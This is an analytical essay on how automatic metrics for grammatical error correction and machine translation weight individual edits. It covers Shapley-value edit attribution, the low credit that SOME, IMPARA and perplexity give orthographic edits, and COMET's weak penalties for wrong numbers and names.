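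In the first two-edit example the shares are 0.70 and 0.30. An edit that lowers the score keeps its minus sign.

An edit's share doesn't show how much the edit changed the score. An edit that raises the score by 0.02 has a share of 1 if it is the only edit in its sentence, but a share of 0.125 if it sits beside an edit worth 0.14. The average share of a class of edits is therefore not the same as its class weight, which is the average change in the score, because the share also depends on how many other edits those sentences contain and how strong they are. The finding that several metrics give orthographic edits little credit is based on average shares.

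### The cost of trying every combination

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the edits. A sentence with $N$ edits has $2^N$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten edits and 32,768 for fifteen. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, the calculation took about 30 seconds per sentence with more than 11 edits. Only about 3% of the correction systems' outputs had that many, but other rewriting tasks, such as text simplification, involve more edits.

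For long sentences, Goto and colleagues average over only $T$ random orders of the edits, which takes about $TN$ scores for $N$ edits. With $T = 64$, this saves work when a sentence has ten or more edits. Ten edits need 640 scores instead of 1,024, and fifteen need 960 instead of 32,768. The time falls to about four seconds per sentence for SOME and IMPARA and under one second for perplexity.

To measure the loss in accuracy, they compared sampled with exact values on JFLEG outputs with 10 to 15 edits.

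| Metric | Average sampling error | Average size of an exact attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| IMPARA | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 19.6 | 34.5 |

Goto and colleagues single out IMPARA because its error exceeds the size of a typical score. SOME's error is about three-quarters of a typical score, which could also easily put two edits in the wrong order. But IMPARA's error of 0.074 is oddly large for a single edit. IMPARA's score lies between 0 and 1, so adding one edit can change it by at most 1. Even if every edit changed the score by the full 1, up in half the orders and down in the other half, the average over 64 independent orders would be off by only about 0.1. An error of 0.074 per edit would require changes nearly that large. The figure would be easier to explain as a total over all the edits in a sentence.

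### Checking the attribution scores

For the main tests, Goto and colleagues used exact values and excluded sentences with more than 15 edits, which left at least 98.9% of each system's outputs. The sentences came from CoNLL-2014, which favours minimal corrections that keep the writer's structure, and JFLEG, which allows freer rewriting for fluency. Five systems corrected them: two versions of GECToR, which tags each word with a change to make, the text-to-text models BART and T5, and GPT-4o mini with two examples in its prompt. The metrics were SOME, IMPARA and negative GPT-2 perplexity.

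One test checks whether the scores stay consistent when edits are merged. It combines all the edits in a sentence whose scores have the same sign into one edit, then recalculates. In the example about the job, [A → The] and [job → work] become a single edit, which should receive 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Shapley values passed this test more often than Add or Sub across benchmarks and metrics. Sub came close, but its ranking of the edits was sometimes unstable, for instance under IMPARA. The result supports using Shapley values with different edit-extraction programs, which place the boundaries between edits differently.

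The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the three methods can differ only on sentences with at least three edits and a mix of positive and negative scores. If every edit in a sentence has a positive score, the merged edit is the whole correction and receives the whole change in score, so all three methods pass automatically. They also pass if a sentence has one positive and one negative edit, because there is nothing to merge.

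The other test checks whether an edit's attribution score is positive when a human judged the edit valid and negative when a human judged it invalid. Goto and colleagues took these judgments from SEEDA, using one annotator's labels for 841 corrections of 200 source sentences. The three metrics agreed with the labels 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Agreement was generally higher when the researchers included edits with larger shares, so the size of a score also carries some information.

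A coin flip is a lenient baseline here. If the annotator accepted 65% of the edits, labeling every edit valid would match the annotator's judgments 65% of the time without using any metric.

JFLEG has no human labels for individual edits, so Goto and colleagues derived labels from its references, and did the same for CoNLL-2014. They counted an output edit as valid if ERRANT found the same edit in the reference. CoNLL-2014 has two references and JFLEG has four. For each output, they kept the reference that agreed best with the attribution scores, which inflates the measured agreement. If the labels were independent coin flips, picking the best of four references would produce 84% agreement on a sentence with two edits. Real references overlap, so the inflation must be smaller, but it may explain part of why agreement was higher on JFLEG than on CoNLL-2014.

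IMPARA agreed best with direct human labels, followed by SOME and then perplexity. With reference-based labels, the order was reversed. Goto and colleagues conclude that reference-based labels may be unsuitable for deciding which metric agrees best with people. Like any reference-based score, these labels count valid edits as wrong if the references lack them.

Agreement with human labels is a poor test of whether an attribution is accurate. If a metric wrongly penalises an edit, an accurate attribution score for that edit is negative and disagrees with the human label. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Goto and colleagues call the agreement a secondary finding and suggest that anyone who wants scores that match human judgment should train a model for that purpose. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a judge for single edits. One version, a pipeline of LLM judges, reaches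 90% agreement on a dataset of human-labelled edits. A developer can use it to check whether an edit is good, but not to find out how SOME or IMPARA weights that edit.

### A sentence with six edits

Goto and colleagues walk through a real correction, in which a system changed *Further more by these evidence u will agree* to *Further more, with this evidence, you will agree.* The system made six edits, three of which added punctuation marks.

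| Edit | SOME | IMPARA | Negative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma after *more* | 0.068 | 0.068 | 250.7 |
| [by → with] | 0.064 | 0.029 | 103.8 |
| [these → this] | 0.033 | 0.124 | 216.0 |
| comma after *evidence* | 0.038 | 0.145 | 67.4 |
| [u → you] | 0.066 | −0.361 | 366.6 |
| final full stop | 0.030 | −0.033 | 261.5 |
| **Whole change** | **0.298** | **−0.027** | **1266.3** |

The correction barely changes the sentence's total IMPARA score. Dividing that change among the edits shows that four of them together raised the score by 0.366, and that [u → you] cancelled nearly all of the gain. Few readers would object to that edit, and it has the largest positive score of the six under perplexity and the second largest under SOME.

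The table also shows why shares are useful. The first comma has an attribution score of 0.068 under both SOME and IMPARA, but it makes up 23% of the total movement under SOME and only 9% under IMPARA, where other edits move the score much further.

Goto and colleagues attribute the strange result to IMPARA and not to their method. But IMPARA's developers did not release the trained model, so Goto and colleagues trained their own copy, and a flaw in that copy could also explain the result. The copy's correlation with human rankings was close to the published figure, but two models can rank systems alike and still weight a particular edit differently. Copies of the same metric sometimes rank systems differently too. *gec-metrics* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) collects published results for copies of two metrics, compared against the same human ranking of systems. Scribendi Score's Pearson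 correlation was 0.951, 0.890 or 0.303, depending on who had built it, while two versions of IMPARA reached 0.974 and 0.961. The paper introduces a software library that provides a shared implementation of ten metrics and a tool for edit-level attribution.

IMPARA's similarity filter is another possible cause. The gec-metrics implementation, documented in *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.impara*, applies the filter at the published cut-off of 0.9. A small edit that takes a sentence's similarity below that cut-off sets the score to 0 and can erase the credit for every other edit.

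Suppose the source has a quality of 0.03. Edit *a* alone raises this to 0.40, edit *b* alone raises it to 0.10, and both together raise it to 0.50. Without the filter, *a* gets 0.385 and *b* gets 0.085. If the fully corrected sentence fails the filter, its score is 0 and the total change is −0.03. Then *a* gets 0.135 and *b* gets −0.165, even though *b* improved the sentence's quality whether it was applied first or second.

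The same thing may have happened to [u → you]. If the six edits together took the sentence below the cut-off, the correction scored 0 and the total change in score was the source's own score with a minus sign. The source would then have scored 0.027, which is believable for a sentence this garbled. SOME and perplexity have no such filter, and neither marks the edit down. No one has tested this explanation in print, but anyone with the trained copy could do so by repeating the calculation with the filter off. If the filter is responsible, the −0.361 correctly describes how IMPARA scored this sentence but would be a poor guide to how it treats [u → you] in sentences that stay well above the cut-off.

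### What the division leaves out

The output still begins with *Further more*, which should be *Furthermore*. The table has no row for this error because the system didn't correct it. Goto and colleagues assume that an uncorrected error cancels out because it appears in both the source and the output, though their preprint said it could still affect the other edits' scores. Under perplexity, for example, an error at the start can change how predictable the later words are, which changes the score of a later fix.

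The omission matters more for ranking systems. In the worked model, system B fixed 10 orthographic errors where system A fixed 40. Attribution would show how much credit B received for its 10 fixes but nothing about the 30 it missed. Applying the method to a human correction that fixes everything could account for those missed errors, but it would require a reference for every sentence.

Edits can also depend on each other. A program may split the change from *model's prediction* to *prediction of the model* into two edits, one that deletes *model's* and one that inserts *of the model*. Applying only the first removes the mention of the model, and applying only the second gives *model's prediction of the model*. The Shapley calculation scores both of these broken versions, which also affects the scores of unrelated edits. Any other edit in the sentence falls between the two linked edits in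 a third of all orders, so a third of its attribution score comes from measurements in a broken sentence.

Goto and colleagues treat all edits as independent because no dataset marks which edits belong together and no program can identify them. They cite CLEME, an edit-based metric that assumes independence and works well. This is fairly weak support, since CLEME never has to score one edit of a linked pair without the other.

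Even without linked edits, most of the sentences scored in the calculation are artificial. A correction with ten edits has 1,024 versions, and only the source and the finished output were written by a person or a system. A learned metric may give unreliable scores to text unlike its training data. IMPARA should be affected least, because Maeda and colleagues trained its quality model on partly corrected sentences. They did so because correction systems often fix some errors and leave others.

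SOME was trained on human ratings of real system outputs. Those outputs also contain leftover errors, but half-finished changes should be rare among them, because a system that inserts *of the model* will normally delete *model's* too. GPT-2 was not trained on learner corrections. Its perplexity can rise sharply on an odd half-corrected phrase, and since the Shapley value is an average, a few versions of the sentence with extreme scores can dominate it.

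### Word-level attribution for translation metrics

Translation has no equivalent of the uncorrected sentence, an earlier text in the same language that a list of edits turns into the output. Researchers have instead looked for the words in a translation that a metric's score depends on. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) did this for COMET and UniTE, another learned metric. COMET makes a separate vector from each text, while UniTE processes the texts together, so its model can compare individual words across them. UniTE can use the source, the reference or both.

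They tried four ways of giving each word of the translation an attribution score:

- **Embedding alignment** compares the word's vector with those of the words in the reference or source, and finds the closest match.
- **Gradient size** measures how sensitive the metric's score is to a small change in the word's vector.
- **Attention** uses the weight that the model's attention mechanism puts on the word.
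- **Attention times gradient** multiplies attention by a measure of how sensitive the score is to the information it carries.

The test data were news and TED talk translations in three language pairs from the 2021 WMT evaluation, in which professionals had marked error spans under MQM. If a metric detects errors, the words inside those spans should stand out. One measure, AUC, is the chance that a word inside an error ranks above a word outside, so guessing gives 0.5. The other, recall at K, takes as many top-ranked words as there are error words and records how many of them are really errors. These are the averages for the best method in each setting, with COMET's two rows differing only in the text used for alignment:

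| Metric | Method | Compared with | AUC | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE | attention times gradient | source | 0.660 | 0.294 |
| UniTE | attention times gradient | reference | 0.684 | 0.351 |
| UniTE | attention times gradient | both | 0.693 | 0.351 |
| COMET | embedding alignment | source | 0.614 | 0.301 |
| COMET | embedding alignment | reference | 0.679 | 0.352 |

The scores contain information about errors, but about two-thirds of the top-ranked words lie outside the marked spans. Adding the source to the reference helps UniTE only slightly, and COMET's average falls a little, to 0.669, when the alignment uses both. Rei and colleagues suggest that reference-based metrics may rely heavily on the reference and sometimes largely ignore the source.

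Most errors in these translations were minor. To examine serious ones, Rei and colleagues used a program to insert invented content into correct Chinese–English translations or to corrupt a negation, name or number, producing 2,610 damaged translations. Invented content was the easiest to find for every metric. With COMET, the attribution scores were much worse at finding the corrupted negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues suspect that the separate vectors are the cause, because two different numbers play the same grammatical role and may get similar vectors, so a wrong one doesn't stand out. This fits the example in which decoding with COMET changed the year of Green's departure from 1970 to 1980.

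COMET's best attribution method compares word vectors and doesn't use the final layers that turn the sentence vectors into a score, a limitation that Rei and colleagues acknowledge. If a wrong number doesn't stand out in the attribution scores, COMET may be penalising it too little, or the method may be missing a penalty that COMET does apply. The attribution scores are also not in units of COMET's output and don't add up to it, so they can't show how many points COMET deducts for a wrong number. Shapley values for edits avoid both problems because they are calculated only from the metric's own scores. To calculate them for translation, someone could correct a flawed translation and treat the corrections as edits.

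## Why some metrics give orthographic edits little credit

To look for patterns across sentences, Goto and colleagues averaged the edits' shares of their sentences' scores by ERRANT error type. They pooled five systems' corrections of the JFLEG validation set, so that no one system's habits would dominate, and kept the 19 types that occurred more than 30 times. SOME, IMPARA and GPT-2 perplexity gave more credit to different types. The only pattern Goto and colleagues single out is that orthographic edits tended to get little credit.

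A heatmap shows the averages, with a row for each metric and a column for each type. Darker cells mean larger average shares, on a scale from 0 to about 0.4, but the cells contain no numbers and the text doesn't name the most favoured types. The paper therefore gives the direction of the finding but no figure for its size.

The wording also varies in ways that change the claim. The abstract refers to a tendency to "ignore" orthographic edits, the main text calls them "downplayed", and Goto and colleagues' conference poster calls them "underrated". An ignored edit doesn't change the score at all, a downplayed edit changes it less than other edits do, and an underrated edit gets less credit than people would give it. The heatmap can support the claim that these edits are downplayed, but the other two claims need different evidence.

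### How orthographic edits can still help a system

A second analysis seems at first to contradict the finding. Goto and colleagues calculated a kind of precision for each error type and system, using SOME on the same JFLEG sentences. They added up the positive shares of a type, $\phi_+$, and the negative shares, $\phi_-$, and computed

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\phi_+}{\phi_+ + |\phi_-|}$$

An edit counts as good if it raised the SOME score. The formula uses no reference or human judgment, so it does not measure precision in ERRANT's sense.

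GPT-4o mini had the highest average SOME score, 0.841, followed by GECToR-2024 (0.812), T5 (0.803), the older GECToR (0.802) and BART (0.789). Goto and colleagues wrote in their preprint that GPT-4o mini's adverb and orthographic edits contributed most to its score, but in the published version they wrote only that these edits contributed "relatively highly".

Precision can't establish either claim, because it leaves out how much credit a type earned in total. Suppose a system makes 100 orthographic edits and 100 verb edits:

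| | Orthographic edits | Verb edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that raise the score | 100, with a share of 0.05 each | 80, with a share of 0.30 each |
| Edits that lower the score | none | 20, with a share of −0.30 each |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average share | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Orthographic edits have perfect precision, yet verb edits contribute more than three times as much. The two published results could both be true, since an orthographic edit can be a safe way to make a small gain.

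High precision on a few types doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's lead either. Its precision was unremarkable overall, and T5 did better on more types but scored 0.038 lower. Goto and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini overcorrects, making more bad edits but also fixing more errors. If so, its lead comes from the number of errors it fixes.

### What a low average can hide

An average of signed shares can be low because large gains and losses cancel out. The precision analysis helps to check this. If a type's shares have an average size of $a$, ignoring signs, and its precision is $p$, then its average signed share is

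$$\bar\phi = (2p-1)\,a$$

At a precision of 0.95, cancellation removes 10% of the average size. At 0.7, the bottom of the colour scale in the precision heatmap, it removes 60%. GPT-4o mini's orthographic edits had relatively high precision under SOME, so cancellation probably isn't the main reason for their low average there. Goto and colleagues did not publish the same analysis for IMPARA or perplexity, so cancellation remains a possible explanation under those metrics.

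The average also depends on how accurate the systems are. If systems often choose the wrong preposition, a metric that penalises those errors will give prepositions a low average share, even if it rewards every correct preposition generously. Restricting the analysis to edits that people judged valid would remove this effect. The effect is probably smaller for capitals, where the right answer is usually clear, so a low average for orthography is stronger evidence of bias in the metric than a low average for prepositions.

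A more serious problem is that an edit's share depends on the other edits in the sentence, which could by itself produce a low average for orthographic edits. If a metric raised its score by the same amount for every edit, an orthographic edit beside four others would get a share of 0.2, while a tense edit beside one other would get 0.5. If these cases were typical, the heatmap would show tense edits with two and a half times the credit of orthographic ones, although the metric weights them equally. That pattern is plausible, since a learner who forgets capitals may well make many other mistakes in the same sentence. Comparing edits only within the same sentence, or multiplying each share by the number of edits in the sentence, would remove most of this distortion. Averaging raw attribution scores by type would also help, at least for SOME, whose scores stay on a fixed scale.

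Pooling the systems also makes the sample look larger than it is. All five systems corrected the same 754 sentences, so an error they all fixed the same way counts five times. A type with 31 occurrences could come from as few as seven different errors.

One could show that a metric ignores orthographic edits by looking at the Shapley values of individual edits instead of their average. Goto and Watanabe (2024), in *文法誤り訂正における参照なし評価尺度を用いた分析的評価法*, an earlier Japanese presentation of the method, point out that an edit that never affects the score has a Shapley value of exactly zero. A metric that ignored capitalization would therefore give every capitalization edit a value of zero, whatever else was in the sentence.

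### Whether readers give these edits more weight

Even if the metrics downplay orthographic edits, this is a bias only if human raters give those edits more weight. The most direct evidence is in *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022), which ranks error types by how much they bother people. Across three classification schemes, including ERRANT, orthography errors are among the most bothersome, along with verb errors, unnecessary words and wrong determiners. Missing words and morphology errors are among the least bothersome. Many types ranked next to each other don't differ significantly, but the more bothersome types are clearly separated from the less bothersome ones.

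If that ranking holds for the people who judge correction systems, a metric that gives orthographic edits less credit than most others has a weighting bias. The three schemes divide errors differently, though, which is some reason for caution. The nearest category in NUCLE, one of the other two schemes, also includes spelling and punctuation.

Other work gives capitalization errors a lower priority. *Exploring Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (2017) sorts grammar errors into severity bands by their effect on human marks. Its "major" band contains errors in form, tense and agreement. Capitalization has a separate category, and improper spacing goes into a miscellaneous one with repeated words. ERRANT puts capitalization and spacing errors in one type, so an average for that type could hide two quite different weights.

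*ErAConD* (2021), a dataset of conversations between English learners and a machine, puts mechanical errors such as missing capitals in its lowest-priority category, on the grounds that intermediate learners know the rules and omit capitals through inattention or because chat is informal. In one message, the sentence structure shows that the user is listing actors, even without capitals or punctuation. This was an annotation decision, so it is weaker evidence about readers than a measurement of their reactions.

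The priority a correction deserves also depends on its purpose. Nagata and Takamura (2022), in *文法誤り訂正への訂正重要度の導入*, propose weighting a correction by how much it changes the meaning that reaches the reader. They measure the distance between a language model's vectors for the words before and after the correction, and give larger distances more weight. A teacher could use these weights to first show learners the errors that most obstruct communication. By this standard, most capitalization corrections would rightly count for little, though a reader might still find missing capitals irritating.

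The SEEDA benchmark contains two human standards that could lead to different conclusions. For its edit-based rankings, Kobayashi and colleagues had annotators find the errors in a source sentence and judge whether each edit was valid and whether it fixed an error. They calculated precision and recall from these yes-or-no labels and ranked the corrections by $F_{0.5}$. A valid capitalization edit and a valid tense edit count equally, so a metric that gives orthographic edits less credit than tense edits is biased relative to these rankings.

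For the sentence-based rankings, the same annotators compared whole corrected sentences using their own judgment, so each could decide how much capitals mattered. The two methods can produce very different rankings. In one case, two corrections tied for first place on their edits, but one of them came fifth on the complete sentences. No one seems to have used the sentence rankings to estimate how much weight annotators give to capitals or spacing.

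Goto and colleagues do not consider the low weight a fault. In their preprint, they warned readers to account for such biases when interpreting attribution scores. In the published paper, they add that the bias is "not necessarily a bad thing" and may have brought reference-free metrics closer to human evaluations. They argue that sentence-level metrics benefit from weighting edits implicitly, but they think biases concerning gender or nationality should be removed.

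Unequal weights are surely sensible in general, since readers care about some errors more than others, but the ranking of bothersome errors suggests that orthography deserves more weight than these metrics give it. The metrics' good overall agreement with human rankings doesn't show that their weights are right, because a metric can have a wrong weight and still correlate highly with human rankings, as in the worked model. A direct test would increase the credit for orthographic edits and check whether agreement with the sentence-based rankings rises or falls.

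### Possible causes in the encoders and tokenisers

The simplest explanation, that the models can't distinguish capital from lower-case letters, doesn't hold for SOME or perplexity and is unlikely to hold for IMPARA. An "uncased" version of BERT converts all text to lower case before processing it, so a metric built on it would be unaffected by pure case changes. But Yoshimura and colleagues built SOME on the cased version, which keeps capitals, as does GPT-2, the model used to compute perplexity. Goto and colleagues used cased BERT for the similarity filter in their copy of IMPARA, and trained its quality model with the settings that Maeda and colleagues describe.

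Spacing is more complicated because each model first splits its input into tokens. BERT's tokeniser splits the text at spaces, separates every punctuation mark, and then breaks words outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces. GPT-2's tokeniser treats a space as part of the token that follows it. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) illustrates orthographic edits with [Bestfriend → best friend] and [THIS → this]. The table adds a case in which only the space before a comma changes:

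| Change | Different input to cased BERT? | Different input to uncased BERT? | Different input to GPT-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [THIS → this] | yes | no | yes |
| [Bestfriend → best friend] | yes | yes | yes |
| [more , with → more, with] | no | no | yes |

In cased BERT, *Bestfriend* becomes *Best* plus at least one more piece, while the correction becomes the two ordinary words *best* and *friend*, so the model can reward the correction. In the comma example, both versions become the same three tokens (*more*, the comma and *with*), so SOME must give them identical scores, however it was trained. GPT-2 has different tokens for a comma that follows a space and one that directly follows a word, so its perplexity can change.

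This blind spot can't explain the low average on JFLEG. The examples that Goto and colleagues print from the test data already have a space before each comma and full stop, as in *Further more , with this evidence , you will agree .* Yoshimura and colleagues' examples have the same format. Punctuation in this field's datasets is commonly separated in advance, so that programs can treat each mark as a token. Because the space before a comma is part of the format, systems have no reason to correct it, and ERRANT has no edit to classify. The remaining spacing edits join or divide words, which does change BERT's input.

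SOME's insensitivity to spacing would matter on text that learners typed themselves, because a system that removed a hundred stray spaces before commas would gain no credit.

### Possible causes in the training

If the models receive different inputs for these edits, the cause is more likely to be how they learned to treat the difference. For SOME, the human rating scales may be responsible. Raters judged grammaticality as perfect, comprehensible, somewhat comprehensible or incomprehensible, and fluency by how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers. A missing capital seldom makes a sentence harder to understand and doesn't change how it sounds. SOME gives the meaning-preservation rating too little weight to make up for this, even if raters thought that a capital changed the meaning.

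The scales don't rule out the opposite, though. Most of the ratings were above 2, so the model had to learn mainly from differences near the top of the scale. A strict rater might well withhold a "perfect" rating because of one missing capital. Finding out what raters did would require comparing the ratings of sentences with and without such errors.

The training sentences may also matter. SOME was trained on systems' corrections of the CoNLL-2013 student essays. If those essays contained few wrong capitals, the model had few examples from which to learn how much to penalize them. Yoshimura and colleagues don't report error counts by type.

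Maeda and colleagues trained IMPARA on distances between BERT's vectors, which resemble Nagata and Takamura's measure of meaning, instead of on human ratings. If BERT's vectors for *paris* and *Paris* are close together, IMPARA learns to give little weight to capitalizing the word. The published example doesn't show whether this happens, because the edit with the largest impact, [Town → town,], also adds a comma.

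Maeda and colleagues also report that changing IMPARA's parallel training text can adapt it to a different domain or correction style. The weight it gives orthographic edits may therefore depend on that text.

GPT-2, which produces the perplexity scores, was trained on web text, much of it informal, so lower-case names and missing capitals may not raise perplexity much. A wrong verb can also make the following words harder to predict, whereas a wrong capital may affect little beyond the word itself. Islam and Magnani's examples fit this account. Changing "can not" to "cannot" lowered perplexity by 8%, compared with 46% for [disease → diseases] and 17% for [love → loves]. But these edits were made in three different sentences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

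### Which systems would gain or lose

If a metric undervalues orthographic edits, systems that fix more of these errors than their rivals score too low relative to those rivals, as system A did in the worked model. The SOME scores on JFLEG show roughly how many extra fixes could change a ranking. A system's score is the average over its sentences, so T5's lead of 0.001 over the older GECToR amounts to about 0.75 points over 754 sentences. Suppose SOME undervalued each orthographic fix by 0.03, about the smallest amount it gave any edit in the example with six edits. If GECToR had fixed 25 more orthographic errors than T5, or about one more in every 30 sentences, the missing credit would account for T5's entire lead.

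GPT-4o mini's lead is much safer, at 0.029 above GECToR-2024, or about 22 points in total. With the same missing credit per fix, GECToR-2024 would need to have fixed about 730 more orthographic errors than GPT-4o mini to close that gap, almost one in every sentence. A wrong orthographic weight could easily change the order of two closely matched systems, but it is very unlikely to have put GPT-4o mini first.

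The bias of 0.03 in these calculations is hypothetical, and no one appears to have measured the real bias or its effect on a ranking. Measuring them would require attribution scores, the number of orthographic errors each system missed, and human ratings of the same outputs to estimate the value of each fix.

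## Controlled changes to corrections and translations

Attribution scores depend on the edits that systems happened to make. Researchers can also make the edits themselves, changing only one thing in a text and recording how far the metric's score moves. The average change over many texts gives the metric's class weight, undistorted by other edits in the sentence.

To show that a metric gives a change the wrong weight, researchers also need to know how much weight human raters give it, and collecting ratings of thousands of altered texts is expensive. They therefore mostly pick changes where they can argue in advance what should happen to the score. For example, a valid correction shouldn't lower it, and two equally good translations should score the same.

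### Valid corrections that lower the score

Choshen and Abend's 2018 method, MAEGE, uses valid corrections from the CoNLL-2014 test set, a collection of learner essays that human annotators corrected and divided into typed edits. MAEGE applies a sentence's edits one at a time in random order, producing a chain of versions from the learner's original to a full correction. One chain applies [left → leave], then [makes → make], then [life patten → pace of life]. Each version has one more error fixed than the last, so it must be better, and the versions can be ranked without human ratings.

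For an edit type $t$, let $S_t$ be all the pairs of versions that differ only in one edit of that type. The metric's average response is

$$\Delta_{m,t} = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{(c,c') \in S_t}\big[m(\text{src},c,R) - m(\text{src},c',R)\big]$$

where $c$ has the edit, $c'$ lacks it, src is the source sentence and $R$ is the set of references. A negative value means that the metric penalises valid corrections of that type.

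Choshen and Abend calculated this for 27 error types and nine measures. None of the nine was a learned metric. Most were formulas that compare the output with references. One, LT, used a rule-based proofreading tool to count the errors left in the output and divided by the number of words. These are some of the averages:

| Correction | Example | BLEU | GLEU | LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form | – | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
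| Missing verb | [∅ → is] | 0.005 | −0.006 | 0.019 |
| Mechanical | [real-life → real life] | 0.004 | −0.014 | 0.014 |
| Noun possessive | [facebook's → Facebook] | −0.011 | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Verb modality | [∅ → may] | −0.029 | −0.075 | −0.001 |

GLEU penalised valid corrections in 22 of the 27 types, and LT did so in 11. Almost every measure gave a sentence a lower score after a modal verb was corrected. Choshen and Abend attribute this to a shortage of references. If no reference includes *may*, inserting it breaks up word sequences that would otherwise have matched.

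LT's average of 0.014 for mechanical corrections, which include capitals, spacing, spelling and punctuation, can be misleading. In a 20-word sentence, each error LT detects lowers the score by 0.05. The average therefore suggests that only about one mechanical fix in four raises the score, by the full 0.05, and that the rest leave it unchanged.

The usual comparison with human rankings could easily miss these penalties. Correction systems of the time often made only about a tenth as many changes as human correctors, and developers had tuned them on metrics that discouraged some types of edit. Their outputs would therefore contain few of those edits for people to judge. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless keep MAEGE separate from meta-evaluation based on human judgments, because it uses neither real system outputs nor human ratings.

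MAEGE's results also depend on how it chooses the source sentence. It picks one at random from the chain, so a metric must sometimes score a "correction" that contains more errors than its source. To test the effect of this, Choshen and Abend created eleven artificial systems that applied between 0 and 10 valid edits per sentence on average, and checked whether each metric ranked the systems with more edits higher. The rank correlation for M² was 0.06 with random sources but 0.88 when the source was always the learner's original. For SARI, a metric from text simplification, it rose from −0.55 to 0.80. They published the results by error type only for random sources, so the random choice of source may be responsible for some of the penalties.

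SOME and IMPARA don't use references, so a shortage of references can't cause the same problem in them. But MAEGE's procedure would work on them too. Unlike the average shares in the heatmap, it would show how much an orthographic edit raises the score, whatever other edits the sentence contains.

### Wrong numbers and names in translations

Amrhein and Sennrich first used MBR decoding to find changes worth testing. Because MBR decoding repeatedly selects translations that the metric overrates, reading these translations can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test may not.

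They trained models to translate between German and English on about 5.6 million sentence pairs, and drew 100 sample translations for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. The utility metrics were BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET, one from 2020 trained to predict direct assessment scores and one from 2021 trained to predict MQM scores. Reading the chosen translations, they noticed that COMET repeatedly selected ones with wrong numbers and names, even where most of the samples had the right ones. In one headline, the name of the Algerian president Tebboune became *Tebboene*.

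To check this at scale, they extracted the numbers from each source and translation and computed an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Some mismatches are harmless, such as translating "3 pm" as "15:00", so they also counted the genuine errors by hand.

| Output chosen by | F1 into English | F1 into German | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | – |
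| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

Beam search, the usual way of approximating the most probable translation, uses no metric and made the fewest errors.

These results alone don't prove that COMET gives numbers too little weight, because MBR decoding uses COMET to compare flawed samples with one another, while COMET was trained to compare translations with human references. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore also selected the sample closest to two human references. The 2021 version's F1 score rose to 91.4 into English and 86.0 into German, so much of its 16.6% error rate probably came from the flawed samples that stood in for references. The 2020 version's scores hardly changed. Both versions now did about as well as BLEU into English but were still three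 to six points behind it into German.

To test how much weight COMET gives to errors in numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich took the human reference as the candidate and made one change to it. They added, deleted or replaced one digit in a number, or swapped the whole number for another. They made the same kinds of change to the letters of names and of randomly chosen nouns. They then measured the drop in COMET's average score against the same 100 samples. For the 2020 version, the average drop was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. Replacing a single digit, such as changing 1970 to 1980, lowered the score by only 0.024 for translation into English and 0.011 into German.

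The comparison with nouns isn't entirely fair, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another ordinary number. COMET could therefore be reacting to the misspelling and not to the change of meaning. Swapping whole words avoids this problem, and the gap remains. A wrong noun lowered the score by 0.320 for translation into English and 0.347 into German, while a wrong number lowered it by 0.064 and 0.040. The gap also remained when Amrhein and Sennrich altered beam search outputs and compared them with human references, which is closer to COMET's intended use. The average drops were 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. BLEU scores, by contrast, fell more for numbers and names than for nouns.

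COMET had seemed to handle numbers well in an earlier test at WMT 2021, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. The two findings are compatible because COMET does penalise a wrong number, but the penalty can be too small to decide the winner in a pool of varied candidates. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the reference with a second human translation, the score moved up or down by 0.111 on average, three times the average penalty for a wrong number. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore win because COMET scores its wording slightly higher.

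Amrhein and Sennrich argue that a wrong number can drastically change a sentence's meaning, which is hard to dispute, but they didn't ask people to rate the altered sentences. They also leave open whether the raters whose scores COMET was trained on penalized wrong numbers. If those raters didn't, COMET may have accurately reproduced their scoring.

### Retraining COMET

Another possible cause is that COMET had seen too few wrong numbers and names in training. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by retraining the 2020 version on its roughly 640,000 original examples plus about 61,000 new ones. To make each new example, they took a real translation, altered a number or name in it, and subtracted a fixed penalty from its human score. They trained one model for each of three penalties. The table shows the average drop in score for each kind of change, and how the metric's system-level correlation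 with human ratings changed, averaged over 18 language pairs:

| Model | Numbers | Names | Nouns | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | – |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | +0.002 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | −0.001 |
| Penalty of 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | +0.006 |

Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that extra training data doesn't fully remove the weakness. The largest penalty closed the average gap between numbers and nouns, but replacing a digit, the hardest change to notice, still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun (0.305 against 0.394 into English). MBR decoding with this model produced fewer wrong numbers and names than before, though in both directions it still did worse than the better of BLEU and chrF++. Adding more altered examples didn't help, perhaps because training then included too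 few intact translations to contrast them with.

They suspect that XLM-R, the multilingual language model inside COMET, had already learned very similar vectors for different numbers, and that later training can't easily make those vectors more distinct.

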